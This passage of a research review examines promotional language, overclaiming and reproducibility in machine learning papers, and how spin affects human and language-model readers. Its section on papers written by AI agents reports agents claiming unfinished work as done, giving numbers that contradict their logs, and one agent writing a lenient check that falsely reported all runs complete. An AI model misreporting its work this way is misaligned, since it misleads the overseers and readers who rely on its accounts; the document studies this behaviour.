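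A rough calculation from the paper's own numbers suggests that AI tools could explain about a third of the rise in the average score. Estimated AI use averaged 15% in 2024 and 2025, and the persona abstracts score about one point higher on average than real abstracts from before 2024. If 15% of recent text were AI-written and had the same one-point advantage, the average score would rise by about 0.15, compared with the actual rise of 0.41.

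True AI use may be higher, though, because the method estimates AI use in the persona abstracts at only 57% on average, when the true figure is 100%. Correcting for that would raise the share to nearly two-thirds. This correction is crude because the personas write abstracts from scratch, while many authors only ask AI to polish theirs. Even so, the corrected share is compatible with other causes, such as a shift towards applied topics.

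GPT-4o might also misjudge framing, much as language models seem to misjudge readability, and the human check included too few real abstracts to rule this out. Rangarajan and Krishnan had six language models rate the readability of NeurIPS abstracts. All six gave higher ratings to abstracts from after 2022, but standard readability formulas showed the opposite trend. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the models respond to the surface fluency of AI-assisted prose.

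A more direct test is to have a model polish human writing and then compare the two versions. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, did this with 3,000 passages from language-processing papers, mostly from introductions. They used GPT-3.5-turbo with ten prompts based on ones their colleagues and students use, such as "Please polish the following text". After polishing, "comprehensive" was 3.6 times as common, "crucial" 3.5 times and "superior" 8.6 times. But "useful" fell by nearly three-quarters and "good" (including "better" and "best") fell by more than half, so the model was partly replacing plain praise with grander praise.

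Many of the same words have become more common in published papers. Miletić and Falk found "comprehensive" 3.4 times as often in papers from mid-2023 to 2024 as in papers from 2020 to 2022. The trend extends beyond language processing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) examines abstracts from MDPI, which publishes journals in many fields, and reports that "robust" rose from 1.7% of abstracts in 2021 to 5.1% in 2025, and "innovative" from 1.5% to 3.2%. Both words are promotional but also on a list of terms associated with AI writing, an overlap they share with "groundbreaking".

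Polishing changes more than promotional words. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) describes a test in which several models polished abstracts written in 2020, before ChatGPT. The polished abstracts had more sophisticated vocabulary and simpler sentence structure.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) examined 638,937 preprint abstracts, including 403,247 in AI. In the AI abstracts, hedging declined after 2022, but the trend in words that express certainty, such as "clearly", did not change significantly. *SciZoom* reports a similar decline in hedging, of 23%, at four large conferences.

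Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute these changes to AI tools, because machine translation, editorial practice and fashion could have contributed. They tested other possible dates for the change, and in 19 of 20 comparisons the largest shift came at November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing makes AI tools a plausible cause, but it doesn't rule out anything else that changed at about the same time.

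The link between AI tools and framing may also change as models change. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had several generations of models rewrite 2,000 abstracts and found that newer models no longer use words such as "delve" and "intricate". Estimates of AI use that depend on such words will therefore go out of date. Prompts also matter. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-6-astra added many qualifications when they asked it to prepare text for peer review. Qiu and colleagues' sample ends with submissions to ICLR 2025, so it provides little evidence of how today's models affect framing.

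### Stock phrases

Miletić and Falk also counted five-word phrases in 37,760 full papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They compared 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to December 2024. The phrase "consistent with their intended use" rose most, from 0.1 to 18.5 uses per million words, which works out to about ten uses in the earlier papers and about 1,900 in the later ones.

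This is almost certainly not a new habit of style. Other phrases near the top of the list include "individual people or offensive content" and "uniquely identify individual people or", with nearly identical frequencies of about 18 per million. The simplest explanation is that all of them come from a single form. Miletić and Falk write that one of these phrases presumably comes from the Responsible NLP Checklist, a set of questions about research practice in natural language processing (NLP). The other phrases are consistent with that source. Anyone who counts phrases automatically could easily mistake text from such forms for boilerplate framing.

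Other phrases do reflect style. "It is important to note" rose from 6.8 to 21.8 uses per million words, and polishing by GPT-3.5-turbo made it about seven times as common. Even at 21.8 uses per million, it appears in at most about one paper in eight. "The state of the art" fell from 11.4 to 3.9 uses per million, but Miletić and Falk left out phrases containing hyphens, so their count misses "state-of-the-art", the form authors use before a noun. The fall therefore doesn't show that authors have stopped claiming it, and Oh's figures for conference abstracts are a better guide.

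No study appears to have counted how often papers open with a remark about rapid progress. The closest figure comes from *SciZoom*, which found the phrase "recent advancements in" in 18 of 16,754 abstracts before ChatGPT and in 288 of 28,192 afterwards, which is still only about 1%. "Novel framework that" rose from 25 abstracts to 345 over the same period.

The count is a poor measure of how common the remark is. It covers the whole abstract rather than the first sentence, and "recent advancements in" doesn't imply speed. It also misses other wordings, such as "recent years have seen rapid progress". Some of the increase may come from a change in vocabulary. When Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5-turbo polish human writing, "advancement" became about 18 times as common. Some authors may have switched from "recent advances in" to "recent advancements in" without mentioning progress more often.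 The Epoch AI writer's "every other AI paper" is only an impression until someone counts the different versions of the remark together.

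## How often claims in machine learning papers exceed their evidence

To find an overclaim, researchers have to check the claim against the experiments, and sometimes run them again. Word counts and rhetorical scores don't test the reported results. Checking takes so long that the older studies cover only small areas of machine learning, but in 2026 two groups used AI agents to test hundreds or thousands of papers from a single conference. No study gives a rate of overclaiming for the whole field. Published failure rates range from 23% of papers to more than 90%, largely because researchers count different things as failures.

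### Routes to an overclaim

A new method can look impressive because the baseline is weak. Suppose a neural network predicts the airflow around a wing in one second, while a conventional program takes 100 seconds but gives a much more accurate answer. If the conventional program could also finish in one second at the network's lower accuracy, "100 times faster" would be an overclaim, even though both timings are correct.

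Authors can also report selectively. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer study whose researchers planned to develop five algorithms but reported only two. Reporting only the best results inflates performance even when nobody means to mislead. If researchers test five equally good algorithms on a small dataset, one will score highest by luck, and that score will overstate how well it works.

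Papers can use a benchmark score to claim a general ability. Bowman cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation. The test covered Chinese news stories translated into English, but most people would expect a human-level translator to handle much more.

Describing a model in human terms can broaden a paper's claim even when the reported results stay the same. For example, if patients rate a chatbot's replies as kinder than a doctor's, the ratings show how patients judged the replies, but they can't support a claim about what happens inside the chatbot, such as "the chatbot feels empathy".

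The results in all these cases may be correct, but other papers report results that are wrong. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an online essay, describes two papers from December 2023 that announced 2.2 million new materials found with AI and said a robotic laboratory had made 41 of them. Critics soon found that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest were already known.

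### Weak baselines in machine learning for fluid equations

The most thorough study of weak baselines concerns partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure vary in space and time. Computers usually solve them approximately, by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce an answer faster. To examine whether they succeeded, McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article available by April 2023 that both used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed with a conventional solver's.

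McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, 76 of which claimed to beat a conventional solver. They judged these 76 by two rules: the comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the baseline must be an efficient method for the problem. Authors often broke the first rule by timing their network against the highly accurate solver that had generated its training data.

In 60 of the 76 articles (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule. Another two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The 79% depends on the judgement of two specialists, but they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains, so larger gains were more likely to rest on a weak baseline.

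McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The conventional solver won seven of them. The results for five of the ten articles were:

| Problem | Published result for machine learning | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (another article) | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
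| Transport by a flow in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The top row shows the most cited article in the review. Its baseline used a 64 by 64 grid, and McGreivy and Hakim replaced it with a different method on a 7 by 7 grid. The network was still faster, but its speed advantage shrank by a factor of more than 100.

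For these ten articles, McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited work on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where conventional solvers may perform best. Because the sample was not random, it would be wrong to conclude that 70% of the claimed gains in the field were illusory.

They also looked for selective reporting. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both kinds and none mentioned only negative ones. Three of the 76 articles compared the network with a stronger baseline in the main text but cited a weaker one in the abstract.

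Another test by McGreivy and Hakim is less convincing. They took 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method that researchers know to be slower than conventional solvers at these problems. Only 8% of these articles gave the relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles in their main review that claimed to beat conventional solvers. McGreivy and Hakim call this a natural experiment, but their main review included only articles that compared speeds somewhere, and they set no such condition for the physics-informed articles. Only seven of the 60 compared speeds at all, and five of those seven (71%) did so in the abstract, which is close to 80%. It is more informative that the other 53 never mentioned a known weakness of their method, though some of the researchers may not have been aiming for speed.

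The review doesn't suggest that most of these authors meant to mislead. Even specialists struggle to predict which conventional method will solve a given equation fastest, and many machine learning researchers have no training in the subject. But honest mistakes should sometimes make the baseline too strong, and nearly all the errors McGreivy and Hakim describe favoured the new method.

### Prediction models in medicine

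Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 2019 that used machine learning to develop cancer models that predict, for example, how long a patient will survive. They searched for words such as "excellent", "optimal" and "perfect", and read each in context. In 35 of the studies (56%), they found at least one such word that was too strong for the evidence.

The review's findings on comparisons between models are more serious than those on strong wording, because a strong word doesn't necessarily mislead a reader who can see the numbers. Of the 36 studies that developed several models, 32 compared them in the discussion section, but none had listed this comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients it would require. In 20 of the 32, the authors named a better model without explicitly comparing it with the others. A difference between two models in a small study may be due to chance,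 so "the neural network performed best" can easily be an overclaim.

The results also didn't match the stated methods in 15 of the 62 studies (24% in the review's text, but 27% in its abstract). In 13 of these the researchers had added analyses, which isn't misleading in itself, and in two they had left some out. The true number of studies with omissions is probably higher, because none of the 62 had an available protocol, a plan written before the analysis. Dhiman and colleagues could only compare the results with a methods section that the researchers may have written after seeing them.

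Later work has concentrated on faults in the evidence itself, especially leakage, which occurs when information from the test data reaches a model during training. For example, if scans of the same patient appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient rather than the disease. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* counts about 650 affected papers across 30 fields, most of them medical. This is a count of known cases rather than a rate, and the essay's writers think it is far too low.

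Leakage can also push other researchers towards overclaiming. The writers say they heard from frustrated scientists who could not publish sound work because their models didn't beat the inflated scores in the literature.

### Two attempts to reproduce ICML 2026 papers

In the summer of 2026, two groups tried to reproduce papers from ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Their results show how hard it is to verify a paper, but many of the failures they recorded don't mean a claim was false.

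From 15 July to 2 August, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran a challenge to reproduce ICML papers. According to the company's post about the results, Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They published 6,816 logbooks of their experiments, and an AI judge gave a verdict on each claim. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. The 51% and 23% overlap because one claim in a paper can hold while another fails.

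Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper, but this seems to count a claim again each time someone tested it. The two highest-ranked participants tested only about five claims per logbook, and the average paper had three logbooks, which would give about 15 tests per paper.

The 23% is a share of papers, and the share of claims that are false could be much smaller. If a typical paper makes five claims and 5% of all claims are false, scattered at random, then about 23% of papers (1 − 0.95⁵) will contain at least one false claim.

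Missing materials explain some of the failures. Hugging Face told agents in its guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released no code, data or trained model. An agent that has to rebuild a method from a written description can fail because it misunderstood a detail or because the paper left one out. An incomplete description is a fault, but it doesn't make the paper's claims false.

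Differences in scale explain other failures. Some experiments need more computing power than participants had, so they ran "toy" versions with less data or much smaller models. A claim about a large model may be true even if the effect doesn't appear in a small one. Hugging Face also let participants replace a commercial model with a similar open one and still count the result as full-scale, provided they documented the change. A failure after such a swap may only show that the result doesn't carry over to the substitute.

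The scoring rules gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy-scale reproduction, and none otherwise. Because a full reproduction and a full falsification earned the same score, participants had no reason to side with the paper. But inconclusive results earned nothing, so participants had a reason to present uncertain findings as decisive.

The verdicts also depended on what each participant chose to test. In a discussion with ProCreations, the second-place participant, a commenter tallied the published verdicts and found 405 claims, from 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical result about a range of values that included its endpoint, 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint and found that the result failed. Another participant tested values inside the range, noticed a failure near the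 endpoint, attributed it to slow convergence and received a "verified" verdict. The judge had assessed each logbook on the evidence in it, so the "verified" verdict was probably wrong here.

The same recount gives a rough rate for individual claims. ProCreations tested 1,942 claims, and the judge marked 83% as verified and 14% as falsified. Another participant had obtained a "verified" verdict for more than half of the falsified claims. Excluding those claims lowers the falsified share to about 6%. The winner's figures were 91% verified and 8% falsified. ProCreations and the winner chose their own papers, so these rates may not hold for the conference as a whole, but they suggest that persistent testers can reproduce most of the claims they try.

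Some of the faults were real. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, code that trained a model towards a different goal from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes inputs the same length. Several authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections. In other cases, reviewers showed that the supposed falsification was wrong.

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, co-founded the second group, SAI. It examined ICML's 168 oral papers, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. In 34 papers, SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims, but it reproduced more than 80% in only eight.

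In the median paper, SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims, depending on the minimum number of testable claims required for inclusion. Leaving out experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed better hardware raises the median to between 42% and 50%, so these experiments explain only part of the shortfall. The rest includes both results that contradict the paper and failures caused by broken code, missing files or incomplete instructions, and Huxiu doesn't give separate figures for them. Four papers can't be repeated exactly because they relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn.

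Cost was another obstacle. SAI estimated that rerunning a paper in full would cost about $8,900 in the median case, more than $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

One of SAI's examples is a clear overclaim. A main selling point of the paper was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but the released model had 6.31% of its parameters trained, about eight times as many. Another paper includes a table of reliability scores from a judge model that doesn't appear in the paper's code. Nobody can check that table, but it may be accurate.

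Huxiu's summary says more than 90% of these top papers failed verification. That figure includes every paper for which SAI reproduced 80% or fewer of the claims, whatever the reason.

Earlier research suggests that replication depends heavily on whether a study's materials are available. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* describes an attempt to replicate 30 highly cited studies. The researchers dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, then fully reproduced six of the remaining 22 and partly reproduced five. They reproduced, at least in part, 86% of the studies that shared both code and data. Sharing may not fully explain that rate, since authors who release their code may also be more careful.

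*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected obstacles that users had reported in the code of 1,149 recent papers. The best AI agent tested spotted an obstacle related to a reported one in about 90% of the papers without running the code, so many of these problems could be found by comparing the paper with its code.

### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents can now write whole papers as well as check them. Because they leave complete code and logs, researchers can compare a paper's claims with what the agent did, which is rarely possible for papers written by people.

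*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine agents on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Scientists who had already published on these subjects, most of them from US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up study and listed the conditions it would have to meet. Each agent then wrote a paper on every problem, with no time limit, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra judged the 135 papers against the conditions.

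Of these, 114 (84%) failed at least one integrity condition, and none met all the scientists' conditions. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. Some discrepancies were small. One paper described 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another described ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

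The 84% is partly a result of strict marking. Each paper had about 18 integrity conditions, and failing one meant failing the check. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each condition independently would pass all 18 only 40% of the time. But strictness isn't the main explanation, since 104 papers would still fail if passing required only 90% of the conditions.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude-Fable-5 planned experiments at two settings but scheduled some of them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments were never run.

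In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined whether the agents had invented their numbers by tracing 211 reported results from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. They found the correct source for 158. Another 47 appeared only in the wrong place, such as a different experiment, and the other six appeared nowhere. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers exist somewhere in the files, and conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers rather than invent them.

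That percentage is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the files for deliberately wrong values close to the reported ones, they found 88% of them. The kinds of errors they found are better evidence. In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error, which looks like a real mix-up. Another paper gave a figure of 1.57 for the extra operations a quantum method needs, but the only match was a logged running time of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

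The failure rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-mark 30 of the papers in a somewhat different set-up, and it passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, which makes it less likely that those agents ranked first only because an OpenAI model marked the papers.

The study has no human-written papers for comparison, so it can't show whether agents overclaim more than people do. The ICML results can't provide that comparison, because the people and agents who tested those papers couldn't see the authors' complete logs.

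### Underclaims

Critics of hype can also make claims that exceed their evidence. Bowman warns that new studies, like old citations, can support outdated criticism, because analysing a model's weaknesses takes time and newer models appear in the meantime. Bowman randomly selected ten papers on pretrained models (models already trained on large amounts of text) from the analysis track of a 2021 language-processing conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from 2018.

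The delay in studying newer models can reverse a conclusion. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a model from 2020, reached 96%. Researchers could have applied most of their methods for analysing BERT to DeBERTa without changes. Someone who read the latest papers would have seen new models' strengths alongside old models' weaknesses, and might have concluded that the strengths weren't real.

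Test design can have a similar effect. Some researchers build a test by keeping only the questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero however capable it is, and similar models will also do badly. Such a test can help to compare models, but a low score on it is weak evidence of their overall ability. Bowman found papers that cited these scores without mentioning how the questions were chosen. One used them to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place", so terms for human abilities can exaggerate a negative claim as well as a positive one.

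Some researchers may stress failures to discourage companies from using harmful systems. Bowman expects this to backfire, because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to critics who call it useless, and may then ignore accurate warnings about bias. Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

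Bowman's evidence consists of examples and small samples, so it doesn't show how common underclaims are. But they still occur, and *Into the Unknown* contains a recent one. In a passage about running times, Lee and colleagues write that GPT-5.6-Sol is the only agent with papers that passed the integrity check. The passage seems to date from an earlier version of the study, with seven agents and 105 papers. Elsewhere, they report that GPT-5.6-Sol passed on six papers out of 15, Claude-Opus-5.5 on four and GPT-6-Astra on 11. The results for the two newer models had made the claim out of date before the paper came out.

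The overall figure of 114 failures in 135 papers (84%) obscures the same change. The seven agents in the earlier version failed on 99 of their 105 papers (94%), while the two newer ones failed on 15 of 30 (50%). GPT-6-Astra failed on four of its 15 (27%), so quoting 84% as the failure rate of "AI agents" would greatly understate how well the best one performed. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks, but they don't name the models. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but GPT-6-Astra's record is a reason not to assume the 80% applies to current systems.

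GPT-6-Astra's lead in integrity doesn't mean it can do the scientists' research for them. None of its 15 papers met all of their conditions for success, although four met at least 90%.

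## Whether promotional wording changes readers' judgement

Spin can change how people judge a result, but there is little evidence that praise alone does. Most of the trials on this question use medical abstracts about treatments that failed on their main measure. Spin made cancer researchers slightly more favourable to such treatments and had a much larger effect on a group of mostly health students. An overstated conclusion did not sway primary care doctors when the abstract also gave the main results in full. Spin affected language models more than it affected the cancer researchers.

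### Why correlations can't settle the question

Stavrova and colleagues analysed over 130,000 abstracts and found that those with more promotional language received more citations and public attention. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell cite analyses that also link promotional language to success in winning grants, but note that evidence of causation is lacking.

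Both patterns could arise even if wording influenced nobody. Papers with important findings or well-known authors may have both bolder wording and more citations. For grants, the main confounder is the quality of the idea. Peng and colleagues found that applications with more promotional words also scored slightly higher for innovativeness, so funders may have been rewarding the idea rather than the words. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they can measure them, and quality is hard to measure. Confounding can also hide a real effect, which may be why ICLR reviewers seemed indifferent to framing.

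A randomised trial avoids these problems. Researchers write two versions of the same abstract and randomly assign each reader one of them. With enough readers, the two groups will have similar knowledge and scepticism, so a clear difference in their ratings must come from the text.

The result still depends on how the versions differ. In a trial with the invented near-duplicate filter, comparing the hedged abstract with the promotional one would mainly test the effect of praise, because both contain every measurement. Comparing the hedged abstract with the spun one would also test the effect of hiding the third benchmark.

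### The SPIIN trial

When Chiu and colleagues reviewed 35 reports on spin in 2017, only two had examined its effect on readers. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes the earlier randomised trial, SPIIN. The trial used 30 published abstracts of cancer trials that made a new treatment sound successful, although it had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main measure. The researchers wrote a neutral version of each abstract, within 25 words of the original's length, and replaced the names of treatments with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew.

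Three hundred clinicians took part, and each read one abstract, half of them with spin and half without. They should have been hard to mislead, since all of them had written reports of trials, run trials or reviewed grant applications for French national funders. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, a news report on the study, gives their average ratings on scales from 0 to 10:

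| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 |
| How important was the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 |

The differences in ratings of benefit, rigour and interest in the full article were statistically significant. The effect on perceived benefit was small, at about 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of a spun abstract would rate the benefit higher than a random reader of a neutral one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. The estimated effect on benefit ratings is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35 points.

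Even with spin, the average rating was well below the middle of the scale, so the typical reader doubted that the treatment would help. The lower ratings for rigour suggest that some readers noticed a problem with the spun abstracts.

SPIIN did not test wording alone. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one pair of abstracts from SPIIN, about a drug for advanced breast cancer. Both versions report the same non-significant result for the main measure, the time until the disease progressed. The spun version concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the neutral one says that it was "not more effective". But the spun version also reports that, among patients who responded, the response lasted a median of 19.0 months with treatment A and 10.8 with the alternative. The neutral version omits these figures and adds death rates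 and another non-significant comparison. Some of the difference in ratings could therefore be a reasonable response to different numbers.

### Later trials of spin

*Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017) came closer to isolating the effect of wording. The researchers showed each of 567 Japanese primary care doctors one of five psychiatry abstracts, with either an overstated or an accurate conclusion. The rest of the abstract, including the results for the main measures, was the same in both versions. Doctors who read an overstated conclusion rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.18 for those who read an accurate one. The confidence interval for the difference excludes an increase of more than 0.28 points from overstatement.

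The doctors seem to have noticed the mismatch between results and conclusion. They rated the validity of the overstated conclusions at 3.88 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the accurate ones. More than 60% said they had relied mostly on the results section.

However, some of the overstatements were mild. One "overstated" conclusion said there was strong evidence that the treatment did not relieve the main symptoms, though it might slightly improve sleep and mood. That sentence was unlikely to mislead anyone about the main result. The doctors were also volunteers, and only 11% of those invited opened the study's website, so they may have been keener readers of research than most of their colleagues.

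An effect between 0.07 and 0.28 points would fit both trials' confidence intervals, so the results are less contradictory than they look. The difference in design may also matter. SPIIN's spun abstracts could leave out or play down unfavourable results, whereas Shinohara and colleagues made sure every reader saw the main ones.

In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) used the same data to see which doctors accepted the overstatements. Of those who had led clinical research, 67% rated an overstated conclusion below 5 for validity, compared with 49% of the others. But the experienced researchers were also more likely to give an accurate conclusion a low rating (50% compared with 40%), so they may have been harsher in general as well as better at spotting overstatement. Doctors who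 had practised for longer were more likely to accept an overstated conclusion, but length of practice made no clear difference when the conclusion was accurate.

*Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation* (Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke, 2022) reports the largest effect. Its trial used four versions of an abstract for an invented study of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil. This difference was just statistically significant in two versions (p = 0.04) and just short of significance in the other two (p = 0.06). One abstract in each pair had spin, including a favourable title, phrases such as "much better" and selected results for subgroups such as women.

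The 297 people who finished the study, 81% of them students, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Naranex was better. When the result was non-significant, spin raised the median answer from 1 to 6. When it was significant, the median was 7 with or without spin, which left no room for an increase. Professionals answered much like students.

The move from 1 to 6 may overstate the error that spin caused, because the neutral wording seems to have led readers to underrate the drug. The neutral abstract repeatedly said that there was no statistically significant difference, and at least half of its readers disagreed as strongly as the scale allowed with the statement that Naranex was better. The data don't justify that rating either, because the best estimate favoured Naranex and the evidence was nearly as strong as in the version with p = 0.04. An answer near the middle of the scale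 would have been more sensible.

A trial with abstracts about treatments for depression was inconclusive. In *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026), 91 clinicians and researchers read a version with spin and 99 read one without. The estimated increase in perceived effectiveness from spin was 0.53 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 1.07. The Bayes factor, here the likelihood ratio between an effect and no effect, was only 1.8, so the evidence hardly favoured either.

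Patients and caregivers may be easier to sway than specialists. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested how they responded to news reports about drug studies. Spin raised their average ratings of the treatment's benefit from 5.8 to 7.5 for preclinical studies, from 5.8 to 7.6 for early non-randomised trials and from 4.9 to 7.2 for later randomised trials. Based on the published spread of ratings, these increases are about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly three to four times the effect in SPIIN. The comparison is loose because the texts and readers differed.

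### Praise without spin

Two of the researchers who compiled the list of 139 promotional adjectives tested the effect of promotional wording more directly in a pilot study, *Impact of hype on clinicians’ evaluation of trials* (Millar and Budgell, 2023). They chose four abstracts without hype from journals on spinal care and added six promotional words or phrases to each, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence", without changing the reported results. Twelve chiropractors each read two original and two hyped abstracts. They didn't know that the study was about hype, and the interviewer didn't know which versions they were reading.

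The chiropractors rated each abstract from 0 to 10 on four questions, and none of the differences between versions with and without hype was statistically significant. The average was slightly lower with hype for likelihood of using the findings (6.67 to 6.29), rigour (6.12 to 6.08) and the researchers' competence (6.46 to 6.12), and higher for novelty (5.50 to 6.46). The paper gives the novelty difference as 1.14, but its averages differ by 0.96.

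The chiropractors seem to have remembered few of the added phrases. The hyped abstracts exposed the group to 144 promotional items in total. When Millar and Budgell asked what the chiropractors remembered and what they saw as the studies' strengths, five of them mentioned seven of the items between them.

The larger trial, which began in April 2024, uses a similar design with chiropractic students in the UK, the US and Canada. Neither the students nor the researcher who assigned the abstracts knew which versions the students had. By January 2025, 36 students at three institutions had taken part. The estimated effect of hype on their ratings was 0.067 points on a 10-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and it did not differ significantly between the four questions.

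Millar and Budgell conclude that hype did not appear to bias readers' evaluations in this experiment, but the result is interim and they acknowledge that the sample is small. Judging by their pilot, they would need about 45 participants to detect an effect on novelty ratings as large as the pilot's. In the interim analysis, hype raised novelty ratings by an estimated 0.517 points more than it raised a reference rating. If 0.067 is the effect on that reference, the total effect on novelty would be about 0.58 points. That could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as in the pilot.

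If the added phrases did raise novelty ratings, that wouldn't necessarily be a bias, because some of them carry information. "This is the first study to" is a factual claim about novelty, and readers who believe it should give a higher rating. "An experienced radiologist" gives readers information about the research team. Phrases like these would be overclaims if they were false. A cleaner test would add only words that carry no information, such as "remarkable" or "exciting".

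### Language models as readers

People increasingly use language models to search and summarise research, so the models' response to spin also matters. Yun and colleagues gave SPIIN's 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several models specialised in medicine, and asked the same five questions. Spin raised the models' average rating of the treatment's benefit by 3.38 points, nearly five times the 0.71 for SPIIN's clinicians. Every model, including the medical ones, shifted more than the clinicians had.

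Much of this gap may arise because the models accepted the claims in each abstract. In one pair, the spun version described the increase in cancer detection as "clinically meaningful", while the neutral version reported that the new method was not more effective. GPT-4o Mini gave the treatment 7 out of 10 after the first and 3 after the second. SPIIN's clinicians were sceptical of both kinds of abstract, perhaps because they knew how often promising treatments fail.

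The models could often recognise spin when asked directly. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even models with more than 80% accuracy raised their ratings more than the clinicians did in response to spin. Being able to detect spin was therefore not enough to make a model discount it unprompted.

Yun and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the effect. Telling the models which abstracts contained spin cut the average shift from 3.38 to 1.94 points, and giving each model its own earlier assessment of whether the abstract contained spin cut it to 2.59. Asking a model to check for spin and then rate the treatment in a single prompt cut the shift most, to 1.14.

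The remedies were less reliable on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions. The initial shift was smaller, at 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but the models' own verdicts left it at 2.00. The models also carried spin over into the plain-language summaries they wrote. All 22 models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

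### Language models as reviewers

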